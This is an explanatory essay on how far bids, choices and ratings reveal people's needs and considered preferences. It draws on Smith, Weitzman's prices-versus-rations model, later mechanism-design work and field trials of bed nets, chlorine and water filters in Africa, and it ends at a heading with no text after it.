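# What willingness to pay, choices and ratings reveal about need and considered preference

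## What do demand, need and considered preference mean?

In economics, demand is the quantity of a good that people are willing and able to buy at a given price. It depends on both how much people want the good and how much they can pay, and a sale alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Economists, firms and governments still use sales and other records of choice, such as bids and clicks, to infer what people want. AI developers now do something similar with people's ratings of a system's answers.

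Need and considered preference come more from moral philosophy. A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it or can pay for it. A considered preference is what a person would want if they had the relevant information and had thought it over. Both differ from demand, and much of the argument about markets and public spending depends on how far demand can serve as a proxy for them.

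### Smith's poor man and his coach

In *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities* (*The Wealth of Nations*, 1776, book 1, chapter 7), Adam Smith distinguished effectual demand from absolute demand. A commodity's natural price is just enough to cover the rent, wages and profit, at their ordinary rates, that go into bringing it to market. Smith called the demand of people willing to pay that price "effectual" because it suffices to bring the goods to market. Absolute demand is wider. Smith grants that a very poor man who would like a coach and six (a carriage with a team of six horses) has a demand for one in some sense, but this demand is not effectual, because no one will ever make a coach to satisfy it.

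The distinction affects what producers make, because in Smith's account supply adjusts only to effectual demand. The poor man's wish for a coach therefore has no effect on how many coaches are made. When more of a good reaches the market than the effectual demanders will buy at the natural price, the price falls. Some landlords, labourers or employers then earn less than the usual rate and move their land, labour or capital elsewhere. When too little reaches the market, the price rises and more of these resources move in.

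The same definitions apply to a luxury such as a coach and to necessities such as bread or medicine. A hungry man without money has an absolute demand for bread but no effectual demand for it. The distinction depends on whether people can pay for what they want, regardless of the harm they would suffer without it.

Smith recognized that importance affects price. When a good runs short, some buyers offer more rather than go without. He writes that how far the price climbs depends on the size of the shortage or on the "wealth and wanton luxury" of the competitors. Among competitors of equal wealth, he says, the bidding is more eager when the good matters more to them, which is how he explains the exorbitant price of necessities in a famine or a blockaded town. The condition of equal wealth is important because a famine price shows that bread matters enormously to the people still bidding, but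 not how much it matters to those who dropped out as the price rose, who are likely to be the poorest people in the town.

Economists now usually write "effective demand" for Smith's "effectual demand", but the phrase is better known in the sense Keynes gave it in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. Keynes used it for a quantity that belongs to a whole economy. Employers have a reason to hire more workers as long as the sales proceeds they expect from employing a given number exceed the minimum that would make employing that number worthwhile. Effective demand is the level of expected proceeds at which the two are equal, and it consists of expected spending on consumption and investment. When it is too low, some workers are unemployed. A lack of effective demand in Smith's sense means that a particular person cannot buy a particular thing, and only this sense bears on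 the relation between payment and need.

### What a person would pay, and what a person would take

Smith divided buyers into those who would pay the natural price and those who would not, but modern economists want to measure how much each person would pay. The glossary to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024) gives a standard definition of willingness to pay, which is the largest amount of money a person would pay for a benefit without ending up worse off. A commuter who would pay up to $6 for a coffee and buys one for $4 has a willingness to pay of $6. Someone who sees only the purchase can tell that the commuter's willingness to pay is at least $4.

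Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take to give up a good or to go without an improvement. For example, if a neighbour wants to rehearse a brass band next door on Tuesdays, a householder's willingness to accept is the smallest weekly sum for which she would put up with the noise.

The most a person can pay for something is limited by what he has or can borrow, but there is no such limit on the sum he may refuse to give it up. A man with $200 to his name can offer about $200 for the medicine that keeps him alive, so an analyst who asks only what he would pay will record $200. If he already had the medicine, he might refuse any sum to part with it.

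In its guidelines, EPA prefers to measure changes in well-being by willingness to pay because, in theory, it fully accounts for a person's preferences across trade-offs between income and the benefit. In an appendix, EPA describes the market demand curve as consumers' collective willingness to pay. In both cases, willingness to pay is what people would give up out of their actual incomes, so a total across a population still depends on those incomes. EPA acknowledges in the glossary that the benefit-cost test, which relies on such totals, ignores distributional effects.

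### Need and urgency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes instrumental needs from those the philosopher David Wiggins calls categorical. An instrumental need is a need for something that serves a further purpose. Mary needs a hat, perhaps because she burns easily, and an arsonist needs a match, though his need gives nobody a reason to provide one. Categorical needs are for things human beings must have to avoid harm. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, makes a similar distinction. The need for a toothbrush, a friend or rent money has a weight in moral and political deliberation that the need for a match to light a cigarette, or for money to buy a vacation home, lacks. A tenant who will lose her flat on Friday needs her rent money in this weightier sense, which is the sense at issue when someone asks whether markets meet needs.

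Need in this sense is independent of wanting. People want many things they do not need, and a small child who refuses to eat vegetables still needs them.

Some philosophers doubt that need matters in its own right. Brian Barry argued in 1965 that every claim of need contains a hidden "in order to". If A needs X in order to achieve Y, then Y is what matters, and talk of need adds nothing. Wiggins replies that avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means in the categorical sense, so it is not a further purpose that a person might or might not have. He seems right about the word, but his reply leaves open what counts as harm.

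Another doubt is that a need may just be a want that society has come to expect to satisfy. Many people now count refrigeration, central heating and internet access as needs, though earlier generations thought of them as nice to have. David Miller's account offers a way to resist that conclusion. He holds that a person suffers harm when she cannot live a minimally decent life in her society. Food is therefore a basic need everywhere, while literacy is a need in any technologically advanced society. On this view, needs vary from place to place but do not depend on anyone's wishes. People still dispute what counts as a need, but food and essential medicine, which raise the hardest questions about ability to pay, clearly do.

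Urgency is the moral weight of a person's claim to help. If one friend asks for a lift to the airport for a long-awaited holiday and another asks for a lift to hospital with chest pains, the friend with chest pains has the more urgent claim. This is true even if that friend thinks it may be indigestion and wants the lift less than the other does.

The term in this sense comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, observes that almost any theory of right action needs some standard for comparing what a policy does to different people. He calls a standard subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of those people, and objective otherwise. Subjective standards, he argues, give verdicts about urgency that clash strongly with common intuitions, and people seem in practice to use objective ones. He also admits that the reasons for doing so look inconclusive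 and possibly circular. An objective standard has a price, too. In a later lecture on well-being, Scanlon points out that the measures political philosophers use to judge claims of justice, such as a person's income, liberties or state of health, are very incomplete guides to how well that person's life is going from the person's own point of view. (Wiggins also writes of "urgency", but he means the urgency of preventing a harm, which he keeps separate from how grave the harm would be. Scanlon's is the broader notion.)

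### Choosing and endorsing

A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from what a person chooses. If an apple and a chocolate bar cost the same and a shopper buys the chocolate instead of the apple, an economist infers that she prefers chocolate to apples at that moment and at those prices. The method is attractive because the economist doesn't have to rely on what she says or guess at her state of mind.

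Her considered preference may be for the apple. Suppose she has been trying to eat less sugar, knows what is in the bar, and would say when calm that she wants to be someone who takes the fruit. Philosophers disagree about which conditions of reflection count and why a person's reflective view should have authority over the choice. Whatever the answer, the standard is her own, so reminding her that she meant to take the apple appeals to her considered preference, while telling her to take it because apples are good for her appeals to her health.

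For the same reason, a considered preference is not a need. In an example from James Griffin, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group of scholars must choose between exercise equipment and an extension to their library. The equipment serves their health, so it has some claim to be a need. The extension would satisfy only a desire, but a well-informed one, and the scholars care about it more. Griffin thinks it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment. A person can also need something without having a considered preference for it. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a person can need something merely because he has a desire for it that he cannot get rid of, since going without will harm him. An addict may therefore need a dose even though, on reflection, he wishes he had never wanted it.

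By contrast, the principle that economists call consumer sovereignty holds that production and policy should follow consumers' own choices. Its defenders distrust anyone who claims to know what other people really want, often with good reason. But the principle relies heavily on consumers' choices, which can be a poor guide for production and policy in two quite different ways.

### Two gaps

One patient's drug costs $900 a month. She has only $300 left after rent and food, so she can bid no more than that, and without the drug she will be in hospital by spring. Another patient, with a comfortable salary and a mild form of the same illness, would also pay up to $300, because the drug spares him some discomfort and the money means little to him. Their bids are the same even though she needs the drug far more than he does. This gap between people arises because a bid depends on the bidder's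 money as well as on what the good would do for them, and an extra dollar usually matters more to someone who has less money.

A man picks up his phone at ten in the evening to look at one message, and at 11:40 he is still scrolling through short videos. He puts the phone down annoyed and wishes he had stopped at 10:05. The company that runs the feed has a log of a hundred minutes in which he kept choosing to watch. He did make those choices, but he endorses hardly any of them. This is the gap within a person, between what they choose in the moment and what they would want on reflection.

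Equal incomes would not change how long the man with the phone scrolls, because the videos cost him no money. The patient wants the drug just as much after thinking hard about it, but she has only $300, and perfect self-control would not change that.

The gaps are independent only in that closing one would leave the other open. They can still occur together, as when someone short of money takes an expensive loan in a bad week and regrets it for a year. Equal incomes would not entirely close the gap between people either. Amartya Sen raised a related objection to John Rawls's theory of justice, which judges people's shares by their rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Sen argued that two citizens with the same share may have very different needs. A person whose illness uses up half her income has less left to spend on everything else than a healthy neighbour on the same pay.

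User ratings of AI answers can differ from considered preference because users typically rate an answer on the spot. Developers who train a system on these ratings may therefore reward answers that users would not endorse a week later. Ratings can also give some people's needs more weight than others', but for a different reason than willingness to pay does. A rating costs no money, so a rich user's approval need not count for more than a poor user's, but some people rate often while others never rate answers or never use the system.

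## Does the person who would pay most need the good most?

A high bid can come from a large benefit or from having money to spare, and a short derivation shows how the two combine. Suppose a good would add b units to a person's well-being, and one more dollar would add λ units (λ, the Greek letter lambda, stands for the marginal utility of money). Paying w dollars then costs the person about λw units, as long as w is small next to what they have. The most they would pay is the sum at which this cost equals the benefit, so λw = b, and therefore

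willingness to pay ≈ b / λ

Suppose a poor patient and a rich patient both want a pharmacy's last tube of medicated cream. The cream would give the poor patient 60 units of well-being, and a dollar is worth 3 units to her, so she would pay up to $20. It would give the rich patient only 10 units, but a dollar is worth just 0.1 units to him, so he would pay up to $100. If the pharmacy sells to the highest bidder, the rich patient gets the cream, although it would do the poor patient six times as much good.

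If a dollar were worth the same to two people, the one who bid more for a good would also benefit more from it. In that case, the common belief that markets send goods to the people who value them most would be right. To compare people of different means, an observer also has to know how much a dollar is worth to each of them (λ), and nobody can work that out from their bids.

### What a person would take to go without

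The formula holds only for small purchases because λ rises as a person pays more. Each dollar she gives up matters more to her than the one before, so she will bid less than b/λ for a large purchase. Her willingness to accept a large loss is more than b/λ, because each dollar she receives matters a little less than the one before.

Suppose a woman has $1,000 and her well-being rises with the natural logarithm of her money, so that each doubling adds the same amount. For a good worth 0.01 units of well-being to her, she would pay at most $9.95 and would accept no less than $10.05 to go without it. For a good worth 3 units, she would pay at most about $950 and would accept no less than about $19,086. As the benefit grows, the most she would pay stays below $1,000, while the least she would accept rises without limit.

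Asking people what they would accept to go without a good doesn't remove the influence of income. A woman with $10,000 and the same 3 units at stake would want about $190,855, ten times as much. Poorer people tend to settle for less because each dollar does more for them. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018), in a draft of *Redistribution through Markets*, note that sellers who are poorer than buyers will accept lower prices, other things being equal. Their example is Iran's legal market in kidneys, where the government sets a minimum price partly out of concern for donors. Donors tend to come from poor households, so a low asking price is poor evidence that they can easily spare a kidney.

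A wide gap between what a person would pay for a good and what she would accept to give it up can be a sign that her budget is holding down her bid. It isn't proof, because the gap also appears for goods too cheap to strain anyone's budget. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some participants a coffee mug and found that they typically asked about twice as much to part with it as others would pay to get one. They attributed the gap to people's dislike of losing what they already have. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can also be large when a good has no close substitute. If someone would pay $950 for a treatment but wouldn't give it up for $19,000, an analyst has good reason to distrust the $950 as a measure of what the treatment is worth to her, but the size of the gap doesn't show how badly she needs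 it.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and equal rations

The pharmacy example shows that selling a good can send it to the wrong person, but not that another method would do better. Giving everyone an equal share keeps money from deciding who gets the good, but takes no account of differences in need. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, Weitzman (1977) built a simple model to compare prices with equal shares.

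In the model each consumer buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

units of a scarce good at price p. A and B are the same for everyone. A sets the general level of demand, and B sets how sharply purchases fall as the price rises. λ is again the marginal utility of money, scaled so that it averages 1 across the population, and it is higher for poorer people. ε (epsilon) stands for need and averages zero. Someone with an ε of 1 buys one unit more than the average person on the same income. The price appears as λp because that is what it costs the buyer in well-being.

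The demand equation follows from the assumption that each addition benefits a consumer less than the last. A consumer who already has x units gains (A + ε − x)/B from one more small amount. She buys until that gain falls to λp, and rearranging gives the equation. Weitzman also assumes that need and income are unrelated, so sick people are no poorer on average than healthy ones.

He then defines an ideal allocation. If x̄ is the average amount available per person, each person should ideally get

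x* = x̄ + ε

which is the average share adjusted up or down for need. Each person would buy exactly this much if everyone had the same income and the price balanced supply and demand. To score any other allocation, Weitzman takes the difference between what each person gets and what they should ideally get, squares it, and averages the squares. A higher score means a greater loss.

Under equal rations everyone gets x̄, so each person's allocation is off by ε. The average of ε² is the variance of need, V[ε], and so

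loss under equal rations = V[ε]

Under a market price, average purchases must equal average supply. Since λ averages 1 and ε averages zero, this means that A − Bp = x̄. Putting this back into the demand equation shows that a person buys x̄ + ε + Bp(1 − λ). The first two terms are the ideal amount, and the last is the error, which is positive for richer people and negative for poorer ones. Squaring and averaging it gives

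loss under a market price = (Bp)²V[λ]

A market price therefore does better than equal rations when V[ε] exceeds (Bp)²V[λ] at the price that clears the market. Prices work well when needs vary widely and incomes don't, and rations work well in the opposite case.

For example, let A be 10 and the average supply be 4, so Bp must be 6. Half the people have an ε of +1 and half have an ε of −1, so V[ε] is 1. Suppose first that incomes are very unequal, with λ at 0.5 for the richer half and 1.5 for the poorer half. There are then four kinds of buyer.

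| Buyer | Ideal amount | Bought at the market price | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, greater need | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Richer, lesser need | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Poorer, greater need | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Poorer, lesser need | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Every buyer is 3 units away from the ideal at the market price, for a loss of 9, and 1 unit away under equal rations, for a loss of 1. Within each income group, the price works as its defenders claim, since the needier buyer gets two units more than the less needy one. But a rich buyer with little need gets three times as much as a poor buyer with great need.

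If incomes are closer together, so that λ is 0.9 for the richer half and 1.1 for the poorer half, the four buyers buy 5.6, 3.6, 4.4 and 2.4 units. Each amount is 0.6 units from the ideal, so the loss under the price falls to 0.36, while the loss under rations is still 1. The two methods give equal losses when λ is one-sixth below its average for the richer half and one-sixth above it for the poorer half. The rich buyer with little need and the poor buyer with great need then both buy 4 units, and with any more inequality the rich one buys more.

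Scarcity also affects the result, because a smaller supply raises the price and the income error grows with the square of the price. With λ at 0.85 and 1.15, allocating by price loses 0.81 when the average supply is 4, which is less than rationing loses. If supply falls to 3 while needs and incomes stay the same, allocating by price loses about 1.10, which is more than rationing loses. A famine can have the same effect on the market for bread.

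Weitzman also gives a formula that an analyst could in principle apply to real data. The price's advantage over rationing equals twice the variance of purchases among people on the same income, minus the variance in the whole population. In the first example the variance is 1 among people on the same income and 10 overall, so the advantage is −8 and rationing does better. In the second the variances are 1 and 1.36, so the price does better by 0.64. In practice, an analyst can check how much of the variation in purchases remains once income is held fixed. If most of it remains, the differences in what people buy mostly reflect something other than income.

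The result also doesn't depend on squaring the errors. In an earlier draft, Weitzman (1974) instead added up the well-being people get from the good itself and reached the same condition. On that measure, with B set to 1, average well-being in the first example is 28 units under the price and 32 under equal rations.

### What Weitzman leaves out

Weitzman warns that his treatment of welfare is incomplete. The most important omission is what happens to the money buyers pay, which he says "might just be the most relevant consideration of all", since the money could go to flood victims or to an oil billionaire.

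The first example shows how much it matters who gets the revenue. With B set to 1, the price is $6 a unit and revenue averages $24 a person. Buyers gain an average of 28 units of well-being from the good but lose 15 by paying for it. If an outsider keeps the revenue, they are left with 13, compared with 32 under free rations. If the seller instead shares it equally, giving each person $24, the average rises to 37. All four kinds of buyer are then better off than under free rations, including the poor buyer with little need, who gets $24 in cash and none of the good.

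Letting people trade their rations has the same effect. The poor buyer with little need sells all 4 units, the poor buyer with great need sells 2, and the rich buyers end up with 8 and 6 as before. Weitzman accepts that trading makes everyone better off by their own judgment, but he denies that it gets more of the good to those who need it most. By his measure, the loss is back at 9. Anyone who prefers rations that can't be traded here has to think that the distribution of this good matters in itself, apart from how well off people are overall. Weitzman says that societies sometimes think this about food, shelter, medical care and legal aid. He admits that this view violates consumer sovereignty and that the choice of which goods to include is somewhat arbitrary.

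Weitzman's model measures need by how much a person buys compared with others on the same income. He calls "need" a loaded word and uses it deliberately. A diabetic who buys more insulin than others on her income counts as needing more, and so does a collector who buys more wine than others on his. Someone with a serious illness who doesn't know it counts as needing little. This measure, which Weitzman labels ε, is closer to strength of desire than to need in the sense of avoiding serious harm. Whether the two are the same is a separate dispute in moral philosophy.

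### When a bid is evidence of need

Weitzman compares only two methods, a single price and equal shares. Later economists looked for the best of all possible methods using mechanism design, the study of which rules work best when people know things about themselves that the rule-maker can't see.

In *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, Condorelli (2013) considers an official with a fixed number of identical objects, too few for everyone who wants one. The official cares about some trait of the recipients, such as how much a treatment would help them, but can observe only facts like age and what people would pay. Condorelli concludes that if people who would pay more tend to have more of the trait, the official should sell to the highest bidders, even if the official doesn't care about raising money. If they tend to have less of it, the official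 should ignore bids and use a lottery, or a priority list based on facts like age.

In the second case, the official would ideally serve low bidders first, but then everyone would bid low. The best workable option is to ignore the bids.

One of Condorelli's constructed examples shows that people who bid more can value the object less. People differ in how much they value the object and in how much money matters to them, and each person's bid is their value for the object divided by a measure of how much money matters to them. Among those who would bid 1, values range from 2 to 4 and average about 3.1. Everyone who would bid 2 has a value of 2, about a third less than that average. In this example, a lottery is the best way to allocate the object.

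He thinks flu vaccine may be a real case. Vaccinating someone does more good if they meet many people at work, but officials can't easily check who does. Richer people would pay more for the vaccine but probably meet fewer people at work, so selling doses to the highest bidders would tend to send them to people whose vaccination does less good.

If the trait rises with willingness to pay and then falls, the best method is to cap the bids and hold a lottery among those who reach the cap. If it falls and then rises, the official should set a minimum bid, sell to those who meet it, and hold a lottery among the rest for whatever is left. Whenever a lottery is right, resale has to be illegal, or the winners would sell to the people who would have won an auction.

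Condorelli points out that auctioning scarce medical care would save more lives than a lottery if the people whom treatment would help most were also willing to pay most. So opponents of markets who object that care should go where it saves most lives, not where it earns most money, can't rule out an auction on that principle alone. They also need evidence about who would pay most, which for any particular good has to come from field studies.

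### When to depart from the market price

Condorelli's official puts no value on the money people pay, but Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) count it in the published version of *Redistribution Through Markets*. They describe each person by two hidden quantities, how much that person values the good and how much they value money, and look for the rules that produce the greatest total value. Their calculation therefore includes the revenue missing from Weitzman's.

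How a planner should set prices depends on where the inequality lies. If sellers are mostly poor and buyers mostly rich, or the reverse, the planner can charge buyers more than sellers receive, as a tax does, and divide the proceeds equally among the poorer side. If inequality is large among the buyers or among the sellers, and people's behaviour in the market shows who is poor, a controlled price with some rationing may work better.

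Rationing is wasteful, so it is justified only when the people it helps are severely poor. The supplement to the 2021 article explains why they must value money more than twice as much as the average person does. Suppose a programme buys goods from ten sellers at $10 each. The lowest prices they would accept range evenly from $0 to $10, so they gain $5 each on average, or $50 in all. To help them more, the programme raises the price to $11 but still buys only ten units. An eleventh seller is now willing to sell, so a lottery decides which ten can. Their average gain is $5.50, or $55 in all. The programme spends $10 more, but the sellers gain only $5 more, because the lottery sometimes picks a seller with a higher minimum price over one with a lower minimum. Since half the extra money is lost, the change is worthwhile only if a dollar does more than twice as much good for these sellers as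 it would if the programme shared it among everyone.

A similar threshold applies when a planner sells to buyers. Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, gives each person a welfare weight, which is how much the planner values a dollar in that person's hands. The weights average 1. He assumes that willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, and that everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. A single price is then best if the average weight is 2 or less at every level of willingness to pay.

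That price need not equal the cost of the good. Suppose bids range from $0 to $100, the average weight falls steadily from 1.5 among people who would pay nothing to 0.5 among those who would pay $100, and each unit costs $28 to produce. Dworczak's formula gives a price of $40. Sixty of every hundred people buy, and the extra $12 from each buyer pays for a grant of $7.20 to each of the hundred. The twelve people who would have paid between $28 and $40 go without the good, and the planner accepts this loss to move money towards people who are poorer on average.

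If the average weight exceeds 2 at some level of willingness to pay, there are production costs at which some rationing is best. Buyers can then choose between a high price with certain delivery and a lower price with a chance of missing out. The most eager buyers choose the high price, and what they pay helps to cover the discount for the rest. This works only if low bids come mainly from lack of money. If they come mainly from lack of interest, the discount goes to people who don't care much for the good, however unequal the society is.

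Governments often know something about people before anyone bids, such as whether their income is below a threshold. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, add such information to the model. They find a case for giving away a basic version of a good within a poor group if everyone in the group wants it at least a little and the government can't pay the group cash. They have in mind goods like housing and basic health care. If the government can pay the group cash, it should never give the good free to everyone in it. They also expect market prices to be best in many and perhaps most settings, even for a planner who cares a great deal about the poor. For most cheap everyday goods, what people will pay depends largely on taste, so a low bid is weak evidence of poverty.

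For some goods, the highest bids come from poorer people. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) separately analyses the case in which people who value quality more tend to be poorer. Bus travel might be an example, since people who can afford cars have less use for it. A high bid is then evidence of disadvantage, and the best price in Dworczak's formula is below cost, so the planner subsidises buyers.

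An obvious objection to all these schemes is that governments could redistribute money through income tax and leave prices alone. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) explains that, under a theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, an income tax is all the government needs if people differ only in their ability to earn and their preferences meet a technical condition. The two patients at the pharmacy don't fit that case, because they differ in how much the cream would help them as well as in money. Akbarpour and colleagues add that city governments often run housing and food programmes but have little say over taxes. Still, the objection has force, because much of the difference between the patients' bids comes from their incomes, and cash would let the poor patient bid more for everything she needs, not just the cream.

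### Can anyone compare two people's well-being?

The pharmacy example assumed that one patient would gain 60 units and the other 10. Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, denied that economists have any scientific basis for such a claim. He argued that they can observe which of two things a person prefers, but not how much satisfaction that person gets compared with someone else, and neither person can look into the other's mind to check. Robbins was attacking the argument that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor must raise total satisfaction because a dollar means more to the poor. He thought this argument presented an ethical assumption as a finding of economics.

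In a 1938 reply to critics, Robbins repeated a story about a Brahmin who rejected the utilitarian principle of counting everyone equally, claiming to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but he could think of no scientific way to prove him wrong.

He is right about bids, as the formula for willingness to pay shows. If both of the poor patient's numbers double, so that she gains 120 units and values a dollar at 6, she still bids $20. She also bids $20 if both numbers halve. The supplement by Dworczak and colleagues proves a general version of this. However a planner designs the choices that people face, the planner can learn only the ratio between the value of the good and the value of money, except in a negligible set of cases. In the 2018 draft, they say that a person's "value for money" has no meaning if one considers only that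 person's own preferences.

Some of Robbins's critics answered that we can compare people's needs using evidence other than bids. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that we judge other people's feelings by imagining ourselves in their position, allowing for how they differ from us. These judgments can be wrong, but so can any judgment about another mind, including that someone is in pain. A nurse who sees that one patient can't sleep and another is mildly itchy has evidence about which of them the cream would help more, even if she doesn't know what either would pay.

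Amartya Sen replied that rough comparisons are often enough. If Nero enjoyed watching Rome burn, we can still conclude that the fire reduced the Romans' total well-being without knowing exactly how his pleasure compares with everyone else's suffering. Similarly, the pharmacy example may exaggerate the poor patient's feelings, but the rich patient would stand to gain more only if those feelings were less than a sixth of their stated size. Two people's circumstances are often much closer than this, and then such a rough comparison will not settle who should get the good.

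An economist can also accept most of what Robbins says and still compare people. Dworczak and colleagues show that their results stay the same if the planner chooses a weight for each person to replace the value of money to that person. The planner then makes an ethical judgment about whose gains should count for more, without claiming to have measured anyone's satisfaction. Robbins didn't object to ethical judgments as long as economists didn't present them as science. But an economist who adds up unweighted bids also makes an ethical judgment, by counting the rich patient's $100 as five times as important as the poor patient's $20.

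## What happened when goods for poor people were priced or put up for bidding?

Friedrich Hayek made a case for prices that doesn't depend on comparing one person's well-being with another's. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as which machine is idle or who has surplus stock. No planner could gather all of it in time to use it. Prices get round this problem because they respond to what each person does. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who use tin economise on it even if they have never heard of the mine.

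Some economists would give the poor patient at the pharmacy money and leave the price of the cream alone. They can use the same argument. She knows better than any official whether she most needs cream, rent or shoes this month, and with more money she can act on what she knows. The price can still rise when cream is short, which gives manufacturers a reason to make more.

James Tobin accepted this approach for many goods but not all. In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970), he defended specific egalitarianism, his term for the view that society should distribute certain scarce goods less unequally than the ability to pay for them. His examples included wartime rations, medical care and votes. An economics student could easily prove that selling a vote leaves both buyer and seller better off, yet the law forbids such sales, and few people want to change that.

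Tobin also thought it mattered whether supply could grow. If poor families get cash and spend it on bread, bakers bake more. But if a town has only ten doses of a drug, the same cash mostly pushes up the price, and richer patients can still outbid poorer ones. Giving everyone an equal ration may then work better, although in Weitzman's model that depends on how much needs and incomes vary.

These arguments don't show how well charging for a good directs it to the people who need it. From the 2000s onwards, economists tested this in field trials, mostly with cheap health products in Africa.

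### Bed nets in Kenya

Sleeping under an insecticide-treated bed net protects people from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. At $5 to $7, the nets cost more than most African families can afford, so governments and charities subsidise them. Some charities still charged a small price, a policy known as cost-sharing. They argued that the people who bought nets would be those who needed them, and that paying would make buyers more likely to use them.

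Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested these claims at 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya. They assigned prices to clinics at random. Five clinics gave nets away, five charged 10 Kenyan shillings ($0.15), three charged 20 and three charged 40 ($0.60). The other four offered no nets, as a comparison group. Even the highest price was a tenth of what a net cost and slightly less than pregnant women in the area normally paid.

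Almost every woman took a net when it was free. Compared with free nets, the share who took one was about 7 percentage points lower at 10 shillings and about 17 points lower at 20 shillings. At 40 shillings, about 40% of women bought one.

The researchers tested women's blood for anaemia, which repeated malaria infections can cause, to measure need independently of willingness to pay. Women who bought nets, at any of the three prices, were no more anaemic than women at the comparison clinics. Women who got free nets were less anaemic, but probably because the offer brought some of them back early for a repeat visit, before the benefits of the iron supplements from their last one had worn off. About seven in ten pregnant women in the area were anaemic. All of those who came to the clinic got a net when nets were free, compared with about 40% when nets cost 40 shillings.

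Cohen and Dupas also sent surveyors on unannounced visits to the homes of 226 women who had a net. About 62% said they were using it, and the surveyors saw nearly all of those nets hanging. Women who had paid were no more likely to use their nets than women who hadn't. But few women had bought at 40 shillings, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Many of the women not yet using their nets were waiting for the baby to arrive or for an old net to wear out.

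A further test separated the effect of paying from the effect of being willing to pay. Some women who had already put their money on the counter drew an envelope that might contain a discount or a free net. All of them had been willing to pay the posted price, so any difference in later use between those who paid it and those who paid less or nothing would have come from the payment itself. The researchers found no difference, though again the sample was small.

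Cohen and Dupas report that 65% of the women followed up were using a programme net where nets were free, compared with 15% where they cost 40 shillings. The 15% figure is probably too low, because the follow-up sample included every surveyed woman who had gone without a net but only some of those who had bought one. If about 40% of women bought a net and 62% of buyers used it, about a quarter would have been using one, which is still far less than where nets were free.

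### Why women didn't buy

A woman who would take a free net but won't pay 40 shillings may have little need for it, may not know how useful it is, or may not have the money. Sales figures look the same in each case. If the price had mainly kept out women with little need, the buyers should have been sicker than average, and women given free nets should have used them less. Cohen and Dupas found neither. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, since the government and charities had advertised nets heavily for years and most people knew that shops charged much more.

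Cohen and Dupas conclude that many women were short of cash or had no easy way to save or borrow. Women who bought at 40 shillings were more likely to be able to read and had spent more on transport to the clinic, which suggests they were better off. But the survey included only 28 such buyers, and nobody in the trial received a loan or a cash grant, so the conclusion is based mainly on ruling out other explanations.

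A woman's bid also leaves out her net's benefit to other people. Nets kill mosquitoes, so they protect neighbours who don't have one, especially once about half the community is covered. Cohen and Dupas estimated the effect on child deaths under nine sets of assumptions about how strong this protection is. In all nine, free nets saved more than twice as many children as nets at 40 shillings. Free nets were also cheaper per life saved in five of the nine, even though each one cost the programme more.

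### Water treatment in Zambia and Ghana

In a trial of chlorine for drinking water, prices were better at selecting people who would use the product. For *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sent sellers door to door to about 1,000 households in Lusaka, Zambia. The sellers offered each household a bottle of Clorin, a chlorine solution, at a randomly chosen price. Households that agreed to pay could then receive a surprise discount. The envelope method used in Kenya was copied from this one.

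People who agreed to pay a higher price were more likely to use the chlorine in their water. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, reports that use among buyers rose by 4% for each 10% rise in the price offered. Paying more didn't itself increase use. The researchers found no sign that higher prices kept out poorer or less educated households. Higher prices still reduced the number of households that treated their water, because the fall in sales outweighed the higher rate of use among buyers.

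The two results are compatible. In Zambia, Clorin buyers differed in how interested they were in treating water, and the price partly separated them by interest. In Kenya, almost every woman wanted a net and had just heard from clinic staff why she should have one, so the women differed less in interest and a price could do less to separate them. Even in Zambia, the price selected people who would use chlorine, not necessarily those with the dirtiest water or the sickest children.

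In *Eliciting and utilizing willingness to pay*, Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020) came closer to measuring how much a product helped people who bid different amounts. They sold water filters in northern Ghana using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which a buyer names the most she would pay and then a price is drawn at random. If she names 5 cedis and the draw is 3, she buys the filter for 3. If the draw is 7, she can't buy it. She has no reason to misstate her maximum, because naming less might lose her a bargain and naming more might commit her to a price she would regret.

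The random draw also creates an experiment at every level of willingness to pay. Of two households that each bid 5 cedis, one may get a filter and the other may not, by chance. Comparing many such households shows how the filter affects people willing to pay that much.

Berry and colleagues found that the filters cut diarrhoea among children by a third in the short run, and that low bidders benefited as well as high bidders. A price high enough to exclude the low bidders would have denied their children this benefit. After a year, use had fallen, particularly among low bidders, and households that had bid more both used the filters more and benefited more. Berry and colleagues found that the average long-run benefit was negative for households that had bid less than the median. These families might have relied on a filter they no longer looked after, but this is a guess.

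A household's bid was therefore a better guide to whether it would keep using the filter than to whether its children would benefit at first. Bids were also low compared with the cost of a filter, and implied that families valued the health benefits much less than policymakers usually do. Parents may care less about diarrhoea than officials assume, but they may also have had little money or not known what the filter would do, and the bids alone don't show which.

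### An errand instead of a price

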